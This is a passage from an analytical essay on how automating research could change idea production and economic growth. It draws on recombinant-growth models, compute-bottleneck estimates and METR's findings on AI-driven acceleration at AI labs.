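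The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), left out the tests and measured only judgment. It showed models 92 pairs of AI-written safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers had a clear and confident preference on every pair. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while another researcher would have agreed on an estimated 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and almost every model scored close enough to that for luck to explain the result. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

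The gap between 60% and 77% matters more when there are many candidates. Suppose only one proposal in a group is good, and a judge compares proposals in a knockout tournament. The good one has to win every round, so its chance of winning the tournament falls each time the group doubles.

| Candidates | Judge who guesses | Judge who is right 60% of the time | Judge who is right 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
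| 2 | 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 5% | 21% |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 7% |

With 1,024 candidates, even the better judge usually misses the good one, but it finds it about 12 times as often as the weaker judge. Neither judge is accurate enough to keep up if the number of candidates grows combinatorially while the number of good ones stays the same. Real choices may be harder, because Baig and colleagues excluded close calls.

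However, TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see who was right. The experts agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Si and colleagues' results also suggest that expert opinion of an untested idea is a weak guide to how it will turn out. A model could therefore disagree with the experts and still predict results as well as they do. The low scores show that models don't yet share experts' judgment, but they are weaker evidence that models can't choose good research.

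Chen's agents didn't need good judgment because testing a bad idea took them only half an hour. When an experiment takes months, a researcher has to pick good ideas before seeing any results. Chen and colleagues expect such long experiments to slow automated safety research, since some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days. They propose training models to forecast experimental results, so that agents can save expensive experiments for the most promising ideas.

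### Do AI systems keep having the same ideas?

Adding more AI researchers would help less if they all thought alike. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the AI agents' methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own improved answers, and 95% of their methods for reducing power-seeking used a single family of techniques. The agents had read the same literature and followed its main approach. This didn't obviously hurt their results, since agents that explored more widely did no better. When Chen and colleagues required more novel methods, the winning method worked much better in open-ended tests for power-seeking but worse for flattery.

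In the idea production function, this kind of duplication lowers λ, the exponent on research effort. A thousand copies of one model might mostly repeat one another's work. But copies that share results, as Chen's agents did, can avoid trying the same thing twice.

Science as a whole may be narrowing a little too. In Hao and co-authors' study, scientists who used AI published far more papers, but on a 4.6% narrower range of topics. Oettl notes that they also received 4.8 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier, so individual scientists have good reason to adopt AI even if it narrows their field. If the range of topics were a count, 4.6% fewer topics would mean about 9% fewer pairs to combine, which a modest rise in the number of tested combinations could offset. The narrowing would matter more if the lost topics were the unusual ones that lead to new fields.

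One way to counter this is to search for ideas that people are unlikely to have. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Alien Science*, broke 7,339 papers on language models into short statements and grouped similar ones into 2,457 recurring ideas. They trained one small model on which ideas appear together in papers, to measure whether a combination makes sense, and another on which ideas the same researchers tend to work on, to measure how likely someone is to think of it. They then chose the 300 sets of three ideas, out of 10,000, that scored best on both making sense and being unlikely to occur to anyone.

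When Artiles and colleagues simply asked two leading language models for novel and feasible combinations, the models repeatedly used the same narrow set of popular ideas. The new method drew on a much wider range. On average, its three-idea combinations shared 1.66 ideas with the closest combination in a real paper, compared with 1.01 for random sets.

These measures show that the combinations are varied and plausible, but not that they are good. Artiles and colleagues did not ask experts to rate the combinations and ran no experiments. The method also can't propose an ingredient that isn't already common in the literature, because it discards the 42% of statements that didn't fit into any group. Some of those statements are probably details of particular papers, but a really new idea would also fit no group at first.

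## What happens to growth if the processing of ideas is automated?

If the processing of ideas limits growth, as Weitzman argued, machines that can process ideas should make the economy grow faster. How much faster depends on whether they only make processing cheaper or can also replace every other kind of worker, and on whether any stage of research stays slow. We can work out the effects by changing Weitzman's equations one at a time, although his paper doesn't include these calculations.

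### Processing becomes ten times cheaper

Suppose AI cuts the cost of processing to a tenth, so that each dollar of research produces ten times as many useful ideas. In Weitzman's model, long-run growth is proportional to π′(0)^(1 − α), where π′(0) is the number of ideas a dollar buys and α is the weight of capital in production. If α is one third, growth rises by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. An economy that used to grow by 2% a year would grow by 9.3%, and the rate would then stay constant.

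Growth rises less than tenfold because people need machines and buildings to use new ideas, and those haven't become any cheaper. At first the stock of ideas grows by 20% a year and output by 14%. Capital grows more slowly than the stock of ideas, so each further idea adds less to output, and growth falls toward 9.3% over the next couple of decades.

The factor of 4.6 assumes that the economy keeps investing the same share of its output. In Tsur and Zemel's version, a planner would respond to the higher return by investing more. If ρ, which measures impatience, is 2% and σ, which measures the dislike of uneven consumption, is 1, the return on investment rises from 4% to 18.6% and growth rises from 2% to 16.6%. The economy would then have to invest 89% of its output instead of half, so 4.6 is the more cautious estimate.

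Growth stays higher only if the cost of an idea doesn't rise as ideas accumulate. Suppose instead that the cost doubles whenever the stock of ideas doubles, and that population growth keeps the economy growing. If ideas become ten times cheaper, the stock eventually becomes ten times larger than it would have been, but then grows at the old rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) finds the same difference for a one-time increase in the share of research tasks done by AI. When the remaining tasks are hard to replace, the increase raises long-run growth if φ is 1, but not if φ is below 1.

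### The economy can build its own workers

Weitzman's economy can build more machines but not more people. Now suppose that machines can do every job, in research and everywhere else. The amount of labor, L, then grows in proportion to capital, K, and the production function K^α(AL)^(1−α) becomes

Y = b × K × A^(1−α)

where b is a constant. With a fixed workforce and α at one third, doubling capital raises output by only 26%. Here it doubles output, because the new machines include the workers who use them.

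Output is invested in both capital (K) and ideas (A), so in the long run the two grow in proportion to each other. If we replace K with a multiple of A, output is proportional to A^(2−α), or A^(5/3) if α is one third. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to A^(2/3), so it rises by 59% every time the stock of ideas doubles. If ideas and capital start out growing by 2% a year, the first doubling takes 28 years, the second 17 and the third 11, and the stock of ideas becomes infinite in year 75.

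This explosion comes from having both new ideas and labor that the economy can reproduce, not from the number of combinations. The calculation assumes that an idea already costs the minimum, c, at which point extra candidate ideas make no difference. If each new idea made only two candidates possible, an idea would always cost 1.39c. An economy with the same capital would then start growing at 1.6% instead of 2%, but it would still explode, in year 93. With a fixed workforce, growth stays steady however many combinations there are. If machines could do every job but nobody had any new ideas, growth would be exponential.

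Rising costs only delay the explosion. If the cost of an idea quadruples whenever the stock of ideas doubles, and capital initially grows by 2% a year, the economy explodes in year 225.

Automating only research has a weaker effect. Weitzman's model can't show this, because its research uses the same mix of labor and capital as the rest of the economy. Aghion and colleagues separate them. In one of their examples, people still make all the goods, so output is AL, but machines do all the research:

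dA/dt = K × A^φ

If φ is above zero, incomes become infinite in finite time. If φ is zero, which corresponds to Weitzman's constant cost per idea, growth is exponential, and if φ is negative, growth fades. So as long as people make the goods, growth depends heavily on whether ideas are getting harder to find. If instead machines make all the goods and ideas keep arriving at a constant percentage rate, growth keeps rising, but output never becomes infinite.

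Aghion and colleagues also consider whether AI would change φ itself. The burden of knowledge may not hold AI back, since AI could understand much more of what is known than a person can. But they expect fishing out to affect AI researchers as well, because AI might solve the fishermen's problems but "would not change what is in the pond".

An explosion doesn't always require full automation. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which φ is 0.5 and machines do half the tasks in both research and production. Incomes still become infinite if output responds strongly enough to new ideas. (Charles Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credited the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.) But the example assumes that doing more of one task can always make up for doing less of another. This is a strong assumption for research, where no number of new drug designs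 can replace a clinical trial.

### One stage of research can't be expanded

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how well one input can replace another. When it is 1, the productivities of the stages multiply, as in Oettl's formula. When it is 0.5, the times that the stages take add up. At any value below 1, the slowest stage limits overall productivity, however much the other stages improve.

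Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such slow tasks *weak links*. They calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of costs and the elasticity is ε (epsilon), output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε))

| Share of costs that machines take over | Elasticity of 0.3 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.75 |
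|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to the whole US economy, where software makes up about 2% of output and all cognitive work makes up roughly a third. At their elasticity of 0.3, infinitely good cognitive machines would raise output by less than a fifth. The same formula can describe research, but the table shows that the result depends heavily on the elasticity. If machines took over 99% of research, they could raise its output sevenfold or a millionfold.

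Even a millionfold gain from automating the processing of ideas happens only once. Suppose an economy has 1,000 ideas and its slowest stage can finish 100 new ones a year. The stock of ideas grows by 10% in the first year, by 5% a year after ten years and by 1% after 90, however fast the other stages become. If people get 0.5% better at the slow stage every year, growth in the stock eventually settles at 0.5%. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines can never do some essential task, growth also falls back to the rate at which people improve. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives deciding which hypothesis to test as an example of such a task.

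Some historical evidence supports the idea of weak links. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants, which are just as essential, have improved only modestly, and physical limits constrain their efficiency.

It could take decades to find out whether any links will stay weak. Jones and Tonetti simulated the US economy with machines that improve at their historical pace. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and until about 2100 it looks the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always do 3% of them. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

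These dates are only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate them. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated since 1950, a method they call a "heroic measurement". From its answers, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, this minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

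Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain much of the disagreement between the two groups. The main question is how long the links last, because a task that machines take over in five years delays a growth explosion, while one they can never take over prevents it.

A slow stage needn't limit the number of new ideas if researchers can run enough tests at the same time, but it still slows chains of inventions in which each depends on the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that when AI systems can do a great deal of AI research quickly, the time it takes to develop each new system becomes the limit.

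### Could capacity catch up with the possibilities?

Automation could greatly increase processing capacity, but whether researchers could then test every combination of ideas depends on what counts as a combination. Suppose they have just enough capacity to test every combination of 100 ideas, and that capacity then grows a millionfold. The table shows how large a stock of ideas they could then cover, and how long a stock growing by 2% a year would take to reach that size.

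| What counts as a combination | Stock they could cover | Years until the stock is that large |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 99,500 | 349 |
| Triples | 9,900 | 232 |
| All subsets | 120 | 9 |

If researchers combine ideas only in pairs, a millionfold increase in processing capacity lets them cover a stock of ideas about a thousand times larger, because a thousand times as many ideas form about a million times as many pairs. But if they combine ideas in subsets of any size, the same increase covers only 20 more ideas, because each added idea doubles the number of combinations and 2^20 is about a million.

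Even explosive growth wouldn't let the economy test every pair of ideas unless each test also became much cheaper. In the economy that can build its own workers, output rises in proportion to A^(5/3), while the number of pairs rises in proportion to A². By the time there are a thousand times as many ideas, the economy can pay for 100,000 times as many tests, but there are a million times as many pairs.

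Leaving most combinations untried doesn't have to slow growth. If 1% of candidate ideas work, 1,000 tests produce about ten useful ideas, whether researchers leave 9,000 candidates untested or nine billion. A larger backlog can help if researchers can tell which candidates are most promising.

The same is true in Jones's recipe model, up to a point. Suppose recipe values follow an exponential distribution, and researchers with N ingredients test only 2^(N/2) of the 2^N possible recipes. With 80 ingredients, they test one recipe in a trillion, and with 160, one in 10^24. However many ingredients they have, the best recipe they find is half as productive as the best that exists, so productivity grows at the same percentage rate as if they had tested every recipe.

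However, researchers have to test a million times as many recipes whenever they add 40 ingredients. If the number of tests grows only exponentially, growth fades, as it does when each researcher can evaluate a fixed number of recipes a year. Growth then fades because the number of tests rises too slowly, not because so many recipes remain untried.

### What would make the returns parameter rise?

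AI research is a special case because its output can increase the number of researchers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these gains to population growth. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find.

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) measures returns to software research with a *returns parameter*, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, progress accelerates when r is above 1, stays at a constant percentage rate when r is exactly 1, and slows down when r is below 1.

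If efficiency is proportional to the number of useful ideas, r is related to the idea production function by

r = λ/(1 − φ)

If λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 71% as long as the one before. If λ is still 1 but φ is −1, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long. So once researchers are software, progress can accelerate even if φ is well below 1, whereas with the same φ and a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth would fade.

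Weitzman's model doesn't include r, but we can calculate it from the cost of a useful idea. If ideas are combined in pairs, using the exponential formula and assuming no duplicated work, r is about 2.2 with 2.5 ideas, 1.06 with about ten and 1.005 with about a hundred. Recombination therefore raises r most when ideas are few. As the cost of an idea approaches its minimum, r falls toward 1, where automated research produces steady growth but no acceleration. If ideas then became even slightly more expensive, progress would slow.

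The decline comes later if most candidates can never work. If at most one in a hundred can work, r is still 1.8 at 200 ideas and falls to 1.06 at 1,000. A young field could therefore have an r well above 1 for some time, but not permanently.

r rises with the stock of ideas only if each doubling of the stock cuts the cost of the next idea by a larger percentage than the previous doubling did. If every doubling cuts the cost by 29%, r stays at 2. Weitzman's cost floor rules out a lasting rise because the percentage cuts shrink towards zero. Making tests ten times cheaper once would speed up progress without changing r. Prediction software could raise r if it stayed equally good at finding useful combinations as the number of combinations grew. In the 2019 model by Agrawal and colleagues, this would keep θ constant.

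### Feedback between fields

A field with an r below 1 can still contribute to an explosion if its results help research in other fields. Suppose r is 0.6 for software and 0.6 for chips. Automated researchers who improved only one of them would make slower and slower progress. But doubling the speed of chips also doubles the number of automated researchers, so if they divide their time between software and chips, the gains from each multiply. The two values of r then add up to 1.2, and progress accelerates, at least if we ignore the time it takes to manufacture the new chips.

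Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a more general model of this kind. Research in each field can make research in others more productive, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent it if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's simulation, in which change is slower, gives reason to doubt that they will.

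Using ideas from one field in another is also recombination, and it could raise r more than a larger number of candidates would. The effect depends on how much a new chip, for example, improves software research, rather than on how many pairs of chip and software ideas exist. Aghion and colleagues speculate that AI might make ideas easier to find overall through its effect on recombinant growth, but they don't model this.

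Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three kinds of feedback could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgments, but their ranking fits the calculations from Weitzman's model, because producing more chips is the closest of the three to building more workers and depends least on a steady supply of new ideas.

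## What limits automated research on AI itself?

AI research is the most favorable case for automation because nearly all of it happens on computers. Researchers can quickly program an idea for a better training method and often test it the same day, without recruiting patients or growing crystals. A success can also speed up later research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that designs algorithms. It found improvements that cut language model training time by 1%.

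Automated researchers still need computing power to test ideas, because they have to train models with and without a change to find out whether it helps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing power used to run automated researchers from that used to run experiments or train new models. Any of these uses can run short of computing power, and better software doesn't ease every shortage equally. More efficient AI systems let the same chips run more automated researchers, but they don't reduce the computing power needed for an experiment that takes 1,000 chips a week to run.

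### Time, small tests and judgment

Some tests are also slow. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If each invention in a series depends on the result of such a run, a lab can complete only three or four a year, however fast its researchers think. Many improvements don't need a full run, though. A lab can change the later stages of training, or make an existing model cheaper to operate, in much less time.

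Researchers save time and chips by testing ideas on small models first. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are good enough, a thousand of them take only as much computing power as one full-size run. Some results carry over to larger models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that researchers can forecast a model's strength from its *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training. But a method that improves a small model can fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms that were good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4.

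When tests are expensive, good judgment about which ideas to test becomes more valuable. Chen and colleagues' agents relied on quick trials, but a lab that can afford only four full-size runs a year can't do that. Most models in the TASTE study, however, were little better than chance at judging research proposals.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

If computing power is fixed, the effect of adding automated researchers depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures this. If it is above 1, research can keep speeding up as more researchers are added, but if it is below 1, computing power eventually limits how fast research can go.

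Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor at four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and the cost of renting chips. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that computing power can replace labor fairly easily.

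Their second estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing power. AI models grew so quickly that an experiment at close to full size became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. This gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

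A simplified example shows how the same data can give such different answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company ends up using 100 times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold change in price has led to a hundredfold change in use, so the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the largest models have also become 100 times bigger. Each full-size experiment then costs ten times as much, but each researcher can still run as many as before, so the elasticity is 0.

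These estimates imply very different thresholds for the returns parameter, r. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is above 1, better software alone can produce explosive growth when r is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and labor and computing power matter equally, r has to be above 2. If the elasticity is below 1, φ has to be above 1, in which case a fixed number of human researchers would already have been enough. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Those values are high enough for explosive growth if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is exactly 1 and labor and computing power matter equally.

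Neither estimate of the elasticity is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of full-size experiments constant by definition. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research. And companies may have bought more chips because larger models were more useful, not because chips had become cheaper than people.

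The first estimate is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, the elasticity fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1. Yet they write that labor and computing power came out as substitutes in every version they tried.

### Why the limit might be weak or come late

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calls compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to the idea that better software alone could make AI progress accelerate. But Davidson argues that the bottleneck is weaker, or will arrive later, than the objection implies.

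A limit could exist without mattering soon. The table shows how much research effort rises when labor grows and computing power stays fixed, if each initially accounts for half of research costs.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

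At an elasticity of 0.9, computing power does limit research, but a lab with ten times as much labor would still produce almost as much as it would at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, by contrast, tenfold labor already achieves most of what unlimited labor could. An elasticity just below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration, but progress could still speed up greatly for several years before the ceiling mattered.

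Labor can replace experiments in several ways. Whitfill and Wu suggest that researchers could design experiments more carefully, choose better ideas to test, and run small experiments first. More efficient algorithms also let a lab train a model of a given ability with fewer chips. But Whitfill and Wu point out that these algorithms improve the largest training runs just as much as the experiments. If ideas must be tested at the scale of the largest models, researchers can't run any more tests than before.

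Better prediction of full-size results from small experiments could get around this. If small experiments are a thousandth of the full size, reducing them to a millionth would allow a thousand times as many with the same chips. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed ability to learn from small experiments doesn't change whether growth explodes. To change that, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at it. Similarly, in Agrawal and colleagues' model, growth accelerates only if prediction keeps up with the growing number of combinations.

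Recent theory hasn't resolved the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how AI could take over tasks that only people can do now, but it explicitly leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on computing power as mixed.

### What has made Anthropic faster?

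The strongest evidence that automation is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

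METR estimated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, relying mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. So Anthropic has probably accelerated, but a doubling is only a rough estimate.

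METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If AI is responsible for most of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive, because models improve partly through better software and partly through more training compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if software normally provides half to two thirds of progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

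Better software comes from both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase beyond their usual trend, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software progress. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labor. Good ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, so the labor required might now be about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

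AI's share of the acceleration is smaller if Anthropic also ran more experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but that doesn't cover the chips used for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them proportionally more computing power. In the model Tadepalli uses, labor has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. AI would then account for 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the acceleration, and extra experiments would account for 36%.

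This makes a large difference to how much AI helps each researcher. With the same weights, software progress could triple because researchers became seven times as productive while experiments stayed on trend, or because researchers became three times as productive and had three times as many experiments. Anthropic's overall progress looks the same in both cases.

Tadepalli's argument assumes that Anthropic can add computing power at a steady price. If chips get more expensive as the company uses more of them, it will add fewer, and AI deserves more of the credit. According to an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's figures in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling in chip use to bring AI's share of the credit up to 80%.

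Anthropic appears able to buy many more chips. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The spending covers more than research, but it shows that the company's supply of chips is far from fixed. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. We can infer little from this evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, which is where Davidson disagrees with Whitfill and Wu.

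Cotra and Tadepalli can each explain the acceleration without a richer stock of ideas. The employees METR interviewed mostly describe doing more. Barlark quotes one as saying that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another as saying they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". If ideas are now a bottleneck for some researchers, AI has sped up working through ideas more than coming up with them.

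Code output is an even less direct measure. Anthropic reports that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive. A commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas but finding good ones "about as often as before". If that means as many good ideas per month, the extra tests have achieved nothing. It could also mean as many per test, in which case the number of good ideas has risen with the number of tests, but the commenter hasn't got better at choosing which ideas to test.

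### Is progress faster only where answers are easy to check?

METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can tell whether an answer is right. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

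An earlier acceleration in AI capabilities was uneven in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Companies were also using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. But one of the four measures, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hadn't focused on that kind of work.

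AI research includes easily checked tasks, such as making a program run faster, and open-ended ones, such as deciding which line of research to pursue for the next year. If open-ended work took up a fifth of researchers' time and AI didn't help with it, research labor could become at most five times as productive. So Cotra's estimate of about ten can be right only if AI already helps with some of the open-ended work. Otherwise the estimate is too high, perhaps because extra experiments did more than Cotra assumes.

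The gap between the two kinds of task may also narrow. A lab eventually finds out whether a research direction improved its models, so it could train AI systems on its past choices of direction and their results. But a lab chooses directions far less often than it runs programs, and each choice takes months to assess.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining

Benchmarks can exaggerate progress if companies train their models for the tasks the benchmarks measure. A model's ability to predict text it has never seen is harder to distort in this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5.

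*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models that OpenAI tested on some of its own code held out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier progress was so slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's improvement in that period came from later training and from reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture.

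gw thinks ordinary causes could explain the sudden fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing power that it hadn't been able to use before. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the pace of research. That is roughly 0.05 a year, about a third of the recent rate.

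A model built with two years of research combines many methods that people developed separately, but those methods may not have made each other more useful or easier to find. If ten methods each reduce loss by a small amount and don't affect one another, combining them gives the sum of ten small gains. Researchers could then have found each method individually, as with Jones's ingredients when they don't interact.

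The measurements have other weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI has changed how it divides text into tokens, the units that models predict, and that this change can affect the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI acknowledges that the test data are limited. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes don't show the same break. METR tentatively attributes this discrepancy to differences in how much models benefit from producing longer answers.

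### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that automating a lot of work doesn't necessarily speed up progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment in its organization.

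A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true. Bloom and colleagues found that exponential progress has usually required more and more research effort. AI could provide that extra effort, and so be a major cause of progress, without speeding up progress.

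A steady trend therefore isn't good evidence that AI contributes nothing. It is also possible that automation had begun to help more by November, or that the company's index misses what Kavukcuoglu had in mind. Neither account contains evidence that a larger stock of methods made new ones easier to find.

### How could a lab tell what is speeding it up?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published measures of their total progress, which can rise for several reasons at once. A lab could separate these reasons by recording every experiment it runs, including failures, and tracing which earlier methods each adopted improvement builds on. The table shows what that record should contain if each cause acted alone.

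| Cause of faster progress | Number of experiments | Successes per experiment | Ancestry of adopted methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labor | Rises if people were too busy to run them | About the same, or lower as researchers try weaker ideas | Little change |
| More computing power | Rises, or the experiments get larger | About the same, or higher if larger tests are more reliable | Little change |
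| Better selection | Can stay the same | Rises, even with the same stock of methods | Little change |
| Richer combination | Can stay the same | Rises as the stock of methods grows | More methods that depend on several recent ones |

The last two causes would be the hardest to separate, because a lab usually gets better AI systems and more methods at the same time. Tracing which earlier methods each new one draws on would help. But as with patents, a high share of new methods that combine old ones wouldn't show that good combinations had become easier to find.

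Some of the necessary data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. The data on computing power would help settle Tadepalli's disagreement with METR, but wouldn't show how many ideas succeeded or where they came from.

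The origins of a method are easier to trace in public contests. METR's *Notes* page describes a study that sorted human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each record builds on earlier ones, so researchers can follow how a method spreads and what people combine it with. But the list of records leaves out failed attempts, so researchers can't use it to calculate a success rate. Methods that work on such a small model may not work on a much larger one.

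An experiment could isolate the effect of the stock of known methods. A lab could give identical AI agents the same problem and the same computing budget, but let some use only a tenth of the methods it knows. If the agents with the full collection had twice as many successes, φ would be about 0.3 for that problem. The lab would have to use methods it had never published, because the agents' training data could otherwise include the missing ones.
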